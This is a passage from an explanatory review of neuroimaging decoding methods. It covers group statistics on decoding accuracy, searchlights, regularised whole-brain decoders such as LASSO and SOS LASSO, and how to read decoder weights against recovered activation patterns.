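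The directional multivariate test also detected 718 locations that the non-directional one missed. A shared pattern has to be present in individuals, but the directional test is better at pooling weak evidence for it. Suppose the voxel in the earlier example responds more to A in all 20 people, but by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The expected t for the mean contrast is about 3.2. A separate decoder for each person would often get the direction wrong, so the average accuracy would be only about 51 percent, with a t of little more than 1.

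A location that passes one test and fails another may have fallen just short of the second cut-off. Imperfect alignment between brains could also have hidden a shared pattern. The 49 percent therefore does not mean that people had different patterns in the other half of the locations.

### What an average accuracy above chance means

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) also point out, in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, that a significant result means something different in a t-test on accuracies than in a t-test on contrasts, even though the two look like the same procedure.

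Their argument depends on the difference between an estimated accuracy and a true one. The true accuracy is the average a researcher would get from repeating the experiment endlessly on the same person. An estimate can fall below 50 percent by chance, but the true value cannot, because a region cannot hold less than zero information about the conditions. If the average true accuracy in the population is exactly 50 percent, which is the null hypothesis of the t-test, then everyone's must be exactly 50 percent, since no one can be below 50 to offset someone above it. The null hypothesis therefore means that no one in the population carries the information, and rejecting it shows only that some people do.

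Suppose that five of 20 people have a true accuracy of 65 percent and the other 15 are at chance. The group mean is 53.75 percent. With 200 trials per person, the expected t is about 2.2, enough to pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. A paper might then report that the region represents the difference between A and B, although only a quarter of the participants show the effect. The average of 52.9 percent that Guterstam and colleagues found in the left temporo-parietal junction could likewise reflect a tiny effect in nearly everyone or a larger one in a few.

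In simulations of 17 people, Allefeld and colleagues confirmed that the accuracy test was significant more often when the true contrasts varied more between people, even when the average contrast was zero. The ordinary contrast test was significant less often as this variation increased.

Accuracies below chance are common in practice, and Allefeld and colleagues attribute most of them to noise. When an accuracy is reliably below chance, they suspect that the data violate an assumption of cross-validation, for instance because something changed systematically between runs. They make an exception for a decoder trained on one pair of conditions and tested on another, whose true accuracy can be below chance.

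A minority can also make the contrast test significant. If the five people in the example all respond more to A, their voxel contrasts are about 0.77 standard deviations each, the mean over all 20 people is 0.19, and the expected t is about 2.3, which is significant at 5 percent. A significant mean contrast implies that most people share the effect only if effects are spread symmetrically around the mean, as in the normal distribution that the test assumes. Contrasts can meet this assumption, but accuracies with a mean at chance cannot, unless everyone is exactly at chance.

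### Testing how common the information is

Allefeld and colleagues recommend testing the prevalence of an effect, meaning the share of the population that has it. They propose calling an effect typical if more than half of the population has it. Their test uses the lowest accuracy in the sample. Let m be that accuracy, N the number of people, and p(m) the probability that someone without the information would score at least m. If nobody in the population carries the information, the probability that all N people reach m is

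p(m)^N.

If a share γ of the population carries it, each person either has it or reaches m by luck. Someone who has it reaches m with a probability of at most 1, so the probability that everyone reaches m is at most

[(1 − γ) p(m) + γ]^N.

In the original example, all 20 people have a true accuracy of about 60 percent. The lowest score might be 107 correct out of 200, which someone guessing would reach about 18 percent of the time. If only half the population carried the information, the chance that all 20 people would score at least 107 is at most (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5)²⁰, or about 0.00003, so the researcher can conclude that most people carry it. This upper limit stays below 0.05 for any share of the population up to 83 percent, so the researcher can claim with 95 percent confidence that more than 83 percent carry the information.

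Because the result depends on the lowest score, one participant who fell asleep could ruin it. When only five of the 20 participants carry the information, the lowest score will typically be about 88 out of 200, and the test would fail to show that even one participant carries it. The number of participants also limits the prevalence the test can establish. With 12 participants and a 5 percent significance level, it can never establish a prevalence above 78 percent, however strong the effect.

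Allefeld and colleagues applied the prevalence test to 12 people who looked at objects from four categories, estimating the probabilities by shuffling the labels within each person's data. After correction for multiple tests, about 27 percent of the voxels showed category information in at least some of the population. In about half of those, the lower limit on prevalence was 70 percent, the highest this version of the test could give. The t-test on accuracies found category information in only about 14 percent of voxels. For this dataset, the prevalence test detected more and supported a stronger conclusion, but strong and consistent visual responses suit a test that depends on the participant with the weakest effect.

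They regard the method as only a first solution, and consider prevalence promising for ordinary activation maps too. Researchers still commonly compare average accuracies with chance. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, for example, does so with Bayesian t-tests, which measure the evidence for and against above-chance decoding but do not estimate how many people show it.

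### Brains that do not line up

An effect can also vanish from the group map even when everyone's brain works the same way, because the same voxel coordinates correspond to slightly different tissue in each person. Before a group analysis, software warps each brain to fit a standard template, which aligns the large folds fairly well but leaves some error.

The loss depends on how fine the pattern is. Suppose that preference for A and preference for B alternate across the cortex in a smooth wave, with a distance λ from one A-preferring peak to the next. If the remaining errors in position follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, averaging many people shrinks the wave by a factor of exp(−2π²s²/λ²). With errors of 4 millimetres:

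| Distance between peaks | Share of the contrast left in the group average |
|---|---|
| 40 mm | 82% |
| 20 mm | 45% |
| 10 mm | 4% |
| 5 mm | less than 0.01% |

Decoders trained separately for each person avoid this loss because each is trained and tested on the same brain. The researcher only has to match decoding accuracies across people, and these usually vary more smoothly than the pattern itself. So when decoding succeeds but the group contrast is blank, people could have opposite responses, or the same fine pattern a few millimetres apart.

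Allefeld and colleagues and Gilron and colleagues disagree about how serious this problem is. Allefeld and colleagues consider anatomical alignment too imprecise at the voxel level, and add that people may not have matching fine patterns at all. Gilron and colleagues accept that poor alignment may explain some of their non-directional results, but doubt that it explains all of them, partly because a large univariate literature finds effects in the same voxels across people. That literature is weak evidence about fine patterns, because a 4-millimetre alignment error erases a 10-millimetre pattern but leaves a 40-millimetre one almost intact.

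One solution is to find the region separately in each person with a localiser scan, as Kanwisher and colleagues did for the fusiform face area. Suppose a face-selective patch is a ball with a radius of 6 millimetres, and its centre varies between people by 4 millimetres in each of three directions. Even at the best-placed voxel, fewer than half of the participants would have the patch, so a group map would show less than half of its true response. Measuring the response inside each person's own patch before averaging avoids this loss and keeps the sign of the response.

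A localiser requires a contrast already known to identify the region, and it may not work in every participant. Conclusions about the face patch therefore apply only to people in whom the localiser detects one. A localiser also matches only whole regions across people, so voxel 10 of the region in one person still has no particular counterpart in another.

Researchers use functional alignment to look for those counterparts by matching responses instead of anatomy. Hyperalignment, which Haxby and other colleagues introduced in 2011, transforms each person's voxels to make their responses to shared stimuli, such as a film, as similar as possible to everyone else's. In the simplest case, voxel 1 responds more to faces and voxel 2 responds more to houses in one person, and the reverse is true in another. Swapping the second person's voxels makes the patterns match. Real transformations mix many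 voxels and can recover a fine pattern that people share but anatomical averaging would erase.

That flexibility can also bring back the original problem. Allefeld and colleagues report a warning from Todd and colleagues that aligning patterns also discards their sign, unless the researcher estimates the alignment from separate data. With the 20 people who disagree, an alignment based on the A and B trials could reverse ten people's responses and produce a large, consistent group effect, even if the differences came from reaction time. If the researcher instead estimates the alignment from responses to a film, and the responses to A and B then agree across people, the agreement is evidence of a shared code, because the A and B responses were not used in the alignment.

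## How much does the answer depend on the design of the decoder?

When two researchers apply decoders to the same scans, one may report that information about faces lies in a few patches at the back of the brain, and the other that it extends through all four lobes. Anyone who builds a decoder has to decide which voxels it can combine and how to divide the weight among them, and these decisions can change the map considerably.

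Jolly and Chang (2021), in *Multivariate spatial feature selection in fMRI*, order decoders by spatial scale, from searchlights to single-region decoders to whole-brain decoders. They compare choosing a scale to smoothing, which works best when the filter is as wide as the response. Searchlights suit fine local patterns, such as those for visual features, while whole-brain decoders have been better at predicting pain, guilt and empathy. Researchers rarely know the right scale in advance, but using only a searchlight limits the search to local information.

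### How a searchlight enlarges a small signal

A searchlight map records each decoder's accuracy at the centre of its neighbourhood, wherever in that neighbourhood the information lies. If only one voxel in the brain distinguishes faces from houses, every searchlight that contains it can succeed. Viswanathan, Cieslak and Grafton (2012), in *On the geometric structure of fMRI searchlight-based information maps*, prove that there are as many of these searchlights as there are voxels in one searchlight. The numbers match because distance is symmetric. If voxel A is within three voxels of voxel B, then B is within three voxels of A, so the searchlights that contain the informative voxel are the ones centred on voxels in its own neighbourhood.

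A searchlight with a radius of three voxels contains 123 voxels, so one informative voxel can make 123 positions significant. If each voxel is 3 millimetres across, 0.027 cubic centimetres of informative tissue would appear as a ball of 3.3 cubic centimetres.

Information that two voxels carry only in combination, as in the exclusive-or example, appears in a smaller area of the searchlight map because a searchlight must contain both voxels to decode it. The table gives the number of searchlight positions that could decode the information in each case.

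| Searchlight radius (voxels) | One informative voxel | Two adjacent voxels, informative only together | Two such voxels three apart in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 33 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 123 | 94 | 44 |
| 4 | 257 | 208 | 118 |

A large coloured area may therefore come from a single voxel, and a small one from a pattern that covers more tissue. Increasing the searchlight radius enlarges every coloured area, even though the brain data are the same. A researcher could easily mistake this growth for greater sensitivity.

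Viswanathan and colleagues confirmed the single-voxel result with simulated data from one slice of a brain. Only one voxel differed between the two conditions, by four standard deviations, and each condition had 300 samples. The positions with an accuracy above 80 percent formed an area with exactly the size and shape of the searchlight. Accuracy stayed high out to the searchlight's radius and then dropped, whereas after smoothing it would fade gradually with distance from the informative voxel.

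Their proofs assume that a searchlight always succeeds if it contains informative voxels. With limited data, the uninformative voxels can hide the signal, as in the earlier example of one informative unit among 100. According to *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping*, the map may greatly exaggerate the extent of a small informative region, or the region may fall below the threshold after whole-brain correction. Smoothing the accuracy maps before a group test can make the exaggeration worse.

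A searchlight can also miss information spread over distances larger than its diameter. Suppose that 300 voxels scattered across the frontal and parietal lobes each respond more to faces than to other pictures by 0.2 standard deviations, with independent noise. An ideal decoder that used all of them would be right 96 percent of the time. A searchlight containing only five of them could reach at most 59 percent. Estimating the weights from 90 pictures, with 50 uninformative voxels in the same searchlight, would lower that to about 52 percent, so the searchlight map could be blank throughout both lobes.

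### Two penalties on a whole-brain decoder

A whole-brain decoder can combine those 300 voxels, but it has to estimate tens of thousands of weights from perhaps 100 trials. To keep it from fitting accidents of the training data, researchers use regularisation, which adds a penalty on the weights to the decoder's prediction error:

total cost = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × penalty.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers usually choose it by trying several values and comparing the decoder's accuracy on data outside the training set.

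The two most common penalties are ridge regression, or L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and LASSO, or L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of their absolute values. They treat small weights very differently. In a simple case with independent units, an L2 penalty shrinks every weight by the same proportion. If that proportion is a third, weights of 2, 0.6 and 0.3 become 1.33, 0.4 and 0.2. An L1 penalty reduces every weight by the same amount and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. If that amount is 0.5, the same weights become 1.5, 0.1 and 0. As *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* explains, LASSO therefore selects voxels automatically while it estimates their weights.

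The penalties also differ when several voxels carry the same information. Suppose two voxels have nearly identical signals and the decoder needs a total weight of 1 on them. Putting all the weight on one voxel gives a sum of squares of 1, while dividing it equally gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so ridge regression divides it. The sum of absolute weights is 1 in both cases, so a strong L1 penalty will tend to keep whichever voxel happens to fit the training data slightly better and drop the other.

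Neither ridge regression nor LASSO produces a map of exactly the informative voxels. Ridge regression gives every voxel some weight, even uninformative ones. LASSO gives weight to only a few, and a voxel with zero weight may be uninformative or just redundant with the voxels LASSO kept.

Choosing the penalty whose map looks most sensible is a poor way to decide whether a function extends beyond its established regions, because it favours decoders that find the information where researchers already expect it. *Identifying Neural Signatures from fMRI using Hybrid Principal Components Regression* (2025) compares versions of LASSO applied to principal components, which summarise patterns of activity shared by many voxels. Versions with a modified sparsity penalty predicted at least as well as the standard one and put their weight in regions with an established role in the task. That agreement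 is reassuring if the aim is a useful marker for a known process.

### A test with known answers

Cox and Rogers (2021), in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, compared these methods on simulated recordings in which they knew which units were informative. They trained a small autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a layer of hidden units. It learned 72 patterns, half from category A and half from category B, which could stand for faces and places. They trained it ten times from different random starting weights and treated each trained network as one person in a brain scanner. Each unit's activation, plus random noise, served as the signal of one voxel.

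The networks represented the categories in two ways. Some input and output units were slightly more active for one category, and each preferred the same category in all ten networks. Some hidden units carried a distributed code, in which items of the same category produced similar patterns of activity across the units. But an individual hidden unit might prefer A in one network, B in another and neither in a third. Other units responded to the items without distinguishing the categories, or did not respond at all.

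Cox and Rogers then gave the units imaginary positions in a brain. In the localised layout, all the informative hidden units lay next to one another, in the same place in every network. In the dispersed layout, they were spread across four distant regions among uninformative units, and their exact positions within a region varied between networks. The connections were the same in both layouts, so the networks computed the same thing.

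| Method | Units that each prefer one category | Distributed code, localised layout | Distributed code, dispersed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Found, with the preferred category | Missed | Missed |
| Searchlight (best size) | About half found | Nearly all found | Missed |
| Ridge | Weights did not separate them from other units | Same | Same |
| LASSO | One unit found | Two units found | Same two units found |
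| SOS LASSO | Many found | Nearly all found | Nearly all found |

The contrast missed the distributed code because smoothing and group averaging both cancelled opposite responses. The searchlight detected it only when the informative units were close together and in similar positions across networks. A larger searchlight missed the distributed code even in the localised layout, because it included too many other units.

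Ridge regression and LASSO do not use positions, so the layout made no difference to them. Their held-out accuracies of 59.2 and 57.2 percent, or about 43 and 41 of the 72 patterns, did not differ significantly from each other. Guessing would get 36 right. Yet ridge regression gave a weight to every unit, and its largest weights fell on informative units no more often than expected by chance. LASSO reliably selected only three units, all of them informative, and missed most of the other informative units.

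### Rewarding weights for being close together

SOS LASSO, the method that Cox and Rogers recommend, penalises the weights in a way that encourages some grouping. SOS stands for "sparse overlapping sets". The researcher divides the brain into overlapping neighbourhoods, or sets, each of which includes the voxels at roughly the same location in every participant. A single procedure then fits the decoders for all the participants at once, using the penalty

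penalty = sum over sets of [(1 − γ) × Σ|w| + γ × √(Σw²)].

The Σ|w| term is the LASSO penalty, which favours a small number of voxels. The square root favours choosing them from the same sets. Two weights of 1 add √2, or about 1.41, to the square-root part if they are in one set, but 2 if they are in separate sets. A voxel therefore adds less to the penalty if nearby voxels, in the same person or in someone else, also have nonzero weights. The weights can still differ, so one person's voxel may respond more to faces and another's less. γ sets the strength of the grouping, and at γ = 0 the method becomes ordinary LASSO.

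SOS LASSO reached 68.3 percent accuracy on the simulated recordings, about 49 of the 72 patterns, and was the only method to recover the dispersed code.

The comparison somewhat favours SOS LASSO. In the dispersed layout, the exact positions of informative units varied between networks, but the four regions were the same, and the penalty rewards that kind of regularity. SOS LASSO also pooled evidence from all ten networks, while ridge regression and LASSO were fitted to each network separately. If informative units lay in entirely different regions in each network, pooling would help much less. The tuning procedure could then reduce γ towards zero, but that would bring back LASSO's tendency to miss redundant units.

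### Four maps of the same faces

Cox and Rogers next reanalysed fMRI recordings of ten people from *Temporary Activation of Long-Term Memory Supports Working Memory* (Lewis-Peacock and Postle, 2008). Each person saw 90 pictures once: 30 celebrity faces, 30 famous places and 30 common objects. Cox and Rogers looked for differences in brain activity between the faces and the other pictures.

The whole-brain contrast showed only weaker responses to faces, around the parahippocampal cortex on both sides. A separate test of average activity in the right fusiform face area showed a larger response to faces. Searchlight decoding with a 9-millimetre radius succeeded near the fusiform face area on both sides and in the lateral part of the occipital and temporal lobes. A 12-millimetre radius marked similar but larger areas, as expected with a larger searchlight. LASSO selected voxels in roughly the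 same places as the searchlight, and the signs of its weights showed whether more or less activity there predicted a face.

These three maps fit the usual view that regions towards the back of the brain process faces. The SOS LASSO map included the usual areas, but also the temporal poles at the front of the temporal lobes, parts of the frontal lobes, and parietal regions. More activity in the temporal poles and the upper middle part of the frontal lobes predicted a face, while more activity in the left premotor cortex predicted a place or an object. In other regions, whether more or less activity predicted a face varied between voxels and between people.

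Accuracy does not help us choose between the two whole-brain maps. LASSO was right 88.6 percent of the time and SOS LASSO 86.8 percent, not a significant difference. Cox and Rogers also varied the strength of the grouping. At every strength, the best decoder had a similar accuracy and kept about 200 to 400 voxels per person. They treat this as evidence that their results do not depend on one setting. But the similar accuracies also mean that these recordings give little reason to prefer grouping to no grouping, even though readers would draw quite different conclusions about the brain from the two maps.

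### Is there face information outside the face areas?

A decoder can give weight to a voxel that carries no information of its own, for example to cancel noise in another voxel, so the wide map might have been misleading. Cox and Rogers therefore removed groups of voxels and retrained the decoder, which tests what the remaining voxels contain without relying on the original weights.

They first separated the standard face and place areas, plus a margin of about 3 millimetres, from the rest of the cortex. SOS LASSO was right 83 percent of the time with voxels inside these areas and 87 percent with voxels outside them. There are many more voxels outside, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that they are individually more informative. Some of them may also belong to the face areas, since the boundaries came from a published atlas and the areas' positions vary between people.

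Restricting the decoder to the frontal and parietal lobes largely avoids that problem, and accuracy was still 85.5 percent. LASSO reached 82.2 percent with the same voxels, even though it had selected none of them in the whole-brain analysis. This is strong evidence that LASSO had dropped them because they were redundant. It also means that the main finding, that faces can be decoded from these lobes, does not depend on the new method.

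Cox and Rogers also trained SOS LASSO to distinguish places from faces and objects. It was right 79.3 percent of the time and selected voxels mostly in the areas already known to respond to places. SOS LASSO therefore does not produce a widespread map for every category.

The searchlight failed in the frontal and parietal lobes, which suggests that the information there was too weak or too scattered to decode from any one neighbourhood. Cox and Rogers conclude that distant regions can jointly encode a category. They acknowledge that joint encoding may only mean that many weak signals add up, as in the 300-voxel example, and that their linear decoder cannot distinguish this from a code in which the regions depend on each other.

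The maps themselves are harder to compare because they used different cut-offs. The contrast and searchlight maps had cluster correction, while Cox and Rogers describe both whole-brain decoder maps as uncorrected. The LASSO map used p < 0.002, which could let through about 20 of some 10,000 voxels by chance. The SOS LASSO map was stricter than "uncorrected" suggests. It showed only locations selected in at least eight of the ten people, and in 1,000 analyses with shuffled labels, no location was selected in more than seven people. If the brain contained no information about faces, chance would therefore rarely produce even one such location. But real information in one region could still affect which voxels the decoder selects elsewhere, and the shuffled analyses can't test for this because shuffling removes that information.

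### Faces, famous people and judgements

High accuracy in the frontal and parietal lobes does not establish that these regions process faces themselves. The faces were those of celebrities, and people who recognise one may think of a name, a film or a scandal. Lewis-Peacock and Postle note that judging the pictures relied on long-term memory as well as perception. The SOS LASSO map also included areas that researchers associate with thinking about other people, such as the temporal poles. Those areas might distinguish a known person from a place or an object even when the person's face is not visible.

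The task also differed, because participants rated how much they liked each celebrity or place but how familiar they were with each object. The analysis used the scan from eight to ten seconds after the picture appeared. Because the blood response is delayed, that scan would reflect both looking at the picture and judging it.

The type of judgement probably doesn't explain the wide map, however. Suppose a decoder detected only whether someone was rating liking or familiarity, and labelled every liking trial as a face. It would classify all the faces and objects correctly and all the places incorrectly. Its accuracy would be 67 percent across all pictures, or 75 percent as the average of its accuracy for faces (100 percent) and for other pictures (50 percent). Both figures are well below 85.5 percent. The same signal would also be equally useful for distinguishing places from the other pictures,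 yet the map for places was localised.

Knowledge about people is harder to rule out because only one category contained people. Cox and Rogers argue that the result does not come from peculiarities of the pictures or the task, since established methods found the usual face areas in the same recordings. That argument is weak because, if those methods miss scattered information about faces, they would also miss scattered information about famous people. Using strangers' faces would help, as would checking whether a decoder trained on celebrities' faces also works on their printed names.

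Ten participants is a small sample for a claim about how most brains work. Cox and Rogers cite one earlier study, in which Zhen and colleagues used a univariate method on 42 people and also found a face network in all four lobes. But locations in that network appeared in at most 25 percent of participants, while the SOS LASSO map included only locations found in at least 80 percent. The earlier study therefore supports the conclusion that the network is widespread more than it supports the claim that its locations are consistent across people.

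### Searchlights made of distant voxels

Kumar, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Searching through functional space reveals distributed visual, auditory, and semantic coding*, used a functional searchlight, which defines neighbouring voxels by how similarly they respond instead of how close together they are. It can therefore group voxels on opposite sides of the brain.

To find these groups, they used recordings of people watching a film. Their model describes each person's data as

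X = WS + E,

where X contains every voxel's signal over time, S contains 200 time courses shared by everyone who watched the film, W contains the weight of each voxel on each time course, and E is what remains. A voxel's 200 weights act as coordinates in an abstract space, so voxels with similar weights are close together. The functional searchlight takes each voxel and the 342 nearest to it in this space. That matches the size of an ordinary searchlight shaped like a cube with seven voxels on each side.

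Kumar and colleagues built the space from one half of an episode of *Sherlock* and tested it on the other half, using brain recordings from 16 people. They compared the best 1 percent of functional searchlights with the best 1 percent of ordinary ones. For visual information, they measured which moments of the episode were similar to each other in the brain data, and how closely this pattern matched the one in AlexNet, an artificial network that recognises objects. Functional searchlights improved the match by 5.4 percent on average, and improved a similar match with a network for speech and music by 8.3 percent. For semantic information, they used brain activity to predict numerical summaries of written scene descriptions, and functional searchlights improved the predictions by 94 percent.

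These percentages are relative increases in the margin above chance. In a separate dataset with six categories of pictures, the increase was 12.6 percent. Guessing would score 16.7 percent there, so if ordinary searchlights scored 60 percent, an increase of that size would bring accuracy to about 65.5 percent. The semantic result is much larger, nearly doubling the margin above chance.

The pattern of gains is plausible. The functional searchlight had no advantage for AlexNet's first layer, which detects simple features such as edges, and information about these should be fairly local in the visual cortex. Its advantage was largest for meaning, which many researchers expect to involve much of the brain. In simulated scans, the advantage grew as Kumar and colleagues scattered the informative voxels more widely. In the real data, it persisted when they built searchlights within one hemisphere,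 so it does not come only from combining matching areas on the left and right.

The six-category experiment also avoids the problem of different judgements, because participants did the same task for every category, watching for repeated pictures. The voxels in the best functional searchlights were still more widely spread than those in the best ordinary ones. However, this result combines all six categories, including faces, bodies and landscapes, so it does not show whether the same is true for faces alone.

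A functional searchlight may do better because distant regions contain different parts of the information, so a decoder needs several of them. Alternatively, the regions may contain noisy copies of the same information, and combining copies reduces the noise. Grouping voxels by the similarity of their responses makes copies particularly likely. The information is widespread in both cases, but with copies, a single region could be enough if its signal were less noisy.

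Kumar and colleagues had to choose the number of dimensions and the size of the searchlight, so their claim that their method has no free parameters, unlike SOS LASSO, is generous. They did not have to tune a penalty, though. The method also depends on the film, because if the film does not engage the processes under study, voxels that work together in those processes may end up far apart in the abstract space. Kumar and colleagues give complex tasks that require cognitive control as a possible example.

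### Repeating LASSO to find redundant voxels

A researcher can look for informative voxels that LASSO dropped because others already supplied the same information. A typical procedure is to fit LASSO, set aside the voxels it selected, and fit it again to the rest, repeating until the remaining voxels no longer support accurate predictions. *Reproducibility and Discriminability of Brain Patterns of Semantic Categories* describes a related experiment, in which a decoder distinguished old people from young people. Its accuracy dropped close to chance after the 500 most discriminative voxels were removed. Those voxels came from many areas, including the fusiform gyrus, the temporal lobe and the insula.

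In *Iterated LASSO reveals highly distributed and variable representations*, Li, Colón and colleagues (2025) tested whether iterated LASSO, a simpler method than SOS LASSO, could produce similar results. They decoded faces, places and objects separately in each of eight people, and reported 98 percent accuracy on held-out pictures. The method selected about 8 percent of cortical voxels, many of them outside the usual visual areas.

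*Are Faces, Places, and Objects Encoded in the Same Locations* later evaluated iterated LASSO on two datasets and found much lower accuracy. It used nested cross-validation, which keeps the test pictures out of both voxel selection and the choice of settings.

| Dataset | Iterated LASSO | Standard LASSO | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people | 83.5% | 86.4% | 33% |
| 35 scans | 60.7% | 60.9% | 33% |

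The stricter separation of training and test data may explain part of the drop from 98 percent, but other changes to the procedure could also have contributed. The dataset with eight people is labeled JLP and apparently comes from Jarrod Lewis-Peacock's recordings, which Cox and Rogers had already used. The 35 scans are therefore the more useful replication, and accuracy there was much lower.

Iterated LASSO selected more voxels than standard LASSO without predicting better. The additional voxels may be mostly redundant, but they may also be uninformative, since neither kind would improve accuracy. Decoders that exclude the usual regions provide stronger evidence that information is widespread. In *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, Colón and Rogers (2026) report that a sparse decoder still distinguished faces, places and objects above chance using only voxels outside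 the standard category-selective areas. Because their participants also saw familiar faces, the wider signal could reflect either the face itself or knowledge of the person.

Each participant had two scans, several weeks apart. Decoders trained and tested within a session were right 70.2 percent of the time in the first session and 66.9 percent in the second. A decoder trained on someone's first session scored 65.5 percent on that person's second session, but decoders trained on other people scored only 42.2 percent, where chance is 33 percent. A related abstract, *Neural representations of faces are widely distributed and highly individualized* (2026), reports stable individual differences in 17 people scanned twice.

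The small drop between sessions makes it unlikely that the selection of voxels mostly reflects chance features of one recording. Colón and Rogers interpret the much larger drop between people as evidence that each person's representation is organised differently. But they matched voxels between people by their position in a standard brain, so the drop could also occur if people share the same fine pattern but its location varies by a few millimetres. Functional alignment, estimated from responses to a film, would help distinguish these explanations.

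## When do a decoder's accuracy and weights mislead about location?

A whole-brain decoder can give a large weight to a voxel that carries no information of its own, as an example with two units shows. Researchers still often display the weights as a map of where the information is.

### A useful unit with no information

Suppose unit 1 responds more to faces than to houses by one standard deviation of its noise, and unit 2 responds equally to both. A decoder that uses only unit 1 is right 69 percent of the time, while one that uses only unit 2 is right half the time. The noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the heartbeat affects both. In the earlier notation, δ is (1, 0), and the best weights are

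w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ ∝ (1, −0.9).

The decoder's score is therefore x₁ − 0.9x₂. The subtraction leaves the difference between faces and houses at 1 but removes most of the shared noise. The noise variance falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, so D rises to 1/√0.19, or 2.29, and accuracy rises to 87 percent.

A map of these weights would make the two units look nearly equally important. Someone reading the signs would also wrongly conclude that unit 2 prefers houses. More data would not correct either mistake, because these are the ideal weights.

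The opposite error is possible too. The table shows what happens if unit 2 also responds more to faces, with the same shared noise:

| Unit 2's own difference | Accuracy of unit 2 alone | Best weights | Accuracy of both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | (1, −0.9) | 87% |
| 0.5 | 60% | (1, −0.73) | 75% |
| 0.9 | 67% | (1, 0) | 69% |
| 1 | 69% | (1, 1) | 70% |

In the second row, a unit that prefers faces has a negative weight. In the third row, a unit almost as informative as unit 1 has a weight of zero.

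In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example in which the uninformative unit has twice the weight of the informative one. They warn that a surgeon who used a map of such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Weights match the signal only when the units' noise is uncorrelated, which they say is hardly ever true of real brain recordings.

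### Recovering the signal pattern

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear decoders. For a single decoder it is

a = Σₓw / var(s),

where Σₓ is the covariance of the recorded responses, s is the decoder's score, and a is the recovered pattern. Σₓ includes the differences between conditions as well as the noise. If faces and houses are equally frequent, unit 1's difference adds 0.25 to its variance, so multiplying Σₓ by the weights gives

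unit 1: 1.25 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = 0.44
unit 2: 0.9 × 1 + 1 × (−0.9) = 0.

The variance of the score is also 0.44, so the recovered pattern is (1, 0), which is the true signal. Each entry measures how much a unit's response varies with the decoder's score. Unit 2 shares noise with unit 1, but the score no longer contains the part of the noise that unit 2 can predict, so its entry is 0.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 units in a square grid. The signal was in the upper left and lower left corners. A much stronger distractor, unrelated to the condition, was in the upper left and upper right. They then correlated each method's map with the true signal pattern:

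| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Decoder weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Decoder weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Decoder weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Univariate correlation with the condition | 0.87 |
| Univariate covariance with the condition | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Recovered patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Regularisation brought the weights closer to the truth, but every decoder still gave large weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Those weights appeared consistently across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test. The univariate correlation, which accounts for noise much as a t value does, largely missed the upper left corner because the distractor masked the signal there.

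They found the same problem in real electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. From five minutes of rest with closed eyes, they extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, an oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second. Each component is a weighted sum of 59 electrodes, like a decoder's score. A single source in the brain explained each recovered pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but explained the weights poorly (0.27 to 0.56). All five sets of weights were largest over the centre of the head, although three components came from the back of the brain.

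Weights can also be unstable. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* argues against inferring locations from trained decoders, partly because their solutions vary from run to run. Haufe and colleagues often see considerably different weights for the same person in the same session, but they find that the recovered patterns stay relatively stable.

For a decoder trained by ordinary least squares, without regularisation, the correction produces a pattern proportional to each unit's covariance with the condition. With two conditions, this pattern is a map of the differences in mean response. The decoder predicts better than any single unit, but its corrected map shows nothing that a researcher could not compute one unit at a time. With regularisation, the corrected map no longer matches the univariate map exactly.

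The recovered pattern also depends on the quality of the decoder. Suppose a strong L1 penalty removes unit 2 from the example, leaving weights of (1, 0). The correction then gives (1, 0.72), which wrongly implies that unit 2 carries substantial signal. This happens because the decoder's score now contains all of unit 1's noise, and unit 2 varies with that noise. Haufe and colleagues suggest using held-out accuracy to judge whether a pattern deserves interpretation. That check is sensible but not sufficient, since this decoder is right 69 percent of the time and its pattern is still wrong.

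The correction also cannot separate processes that occur together. If people take longer to respond to houses, the recovered pattern will include regions whose activity varies with reaction time. A univariate map or a searchlight would have the same problem.

### Predictions from the wrong source

A decoder can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the brain's response to the stimulus. In the 2006 Pittsburgh Brain Activity Interpretation Competition, teams used fMRI recordings to predict how viewers had rated segments of a film for features such as objects, sounds and emotions. According to Hebart and Baker, many of the voxels the winning team's decoder used were in the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain, or in other places where the signal typically reflects physiological noise.

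Ventricles contain no neurons that could represent a film. Hebart and Baker suggest that the most predictive voxels may have picked up head movement and changes in physiological noise, for example if viewers moved or breathed differently during a frightening scene. The ventricles could also have worked like unit 2, helping the decoder subtract noise from voxels elsewhere. We can't tell these explanations apart from a map of the weights, but it would help to test whether the ventricle signal predicts the ratings by itself.

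None of this was a fault in the contest. Hebart and Baker say that a decoder built only for prediction should use a non-neural signal if it is present in all the relevant data. Someone studying where the brain represents emotion would have to treat the same signal as a confound. In 2007, the organisers added a separate prize for contributions to understanding the brain.

Differences in variability allowed 58 percent accuracy with one voxel in an earlier example, and they can raise accuracy much further with more voxels and a nonlinear decoder. Suppose a region does not respond to pictures at all, but the researcher estimates each house pattern from a quarter as many trials as each face pattern, so the house estimates have twice the standard deviation. With ten voxels and independent noise, a decoder that labels patterns far from the average as houses can be right 93 percent of the time.

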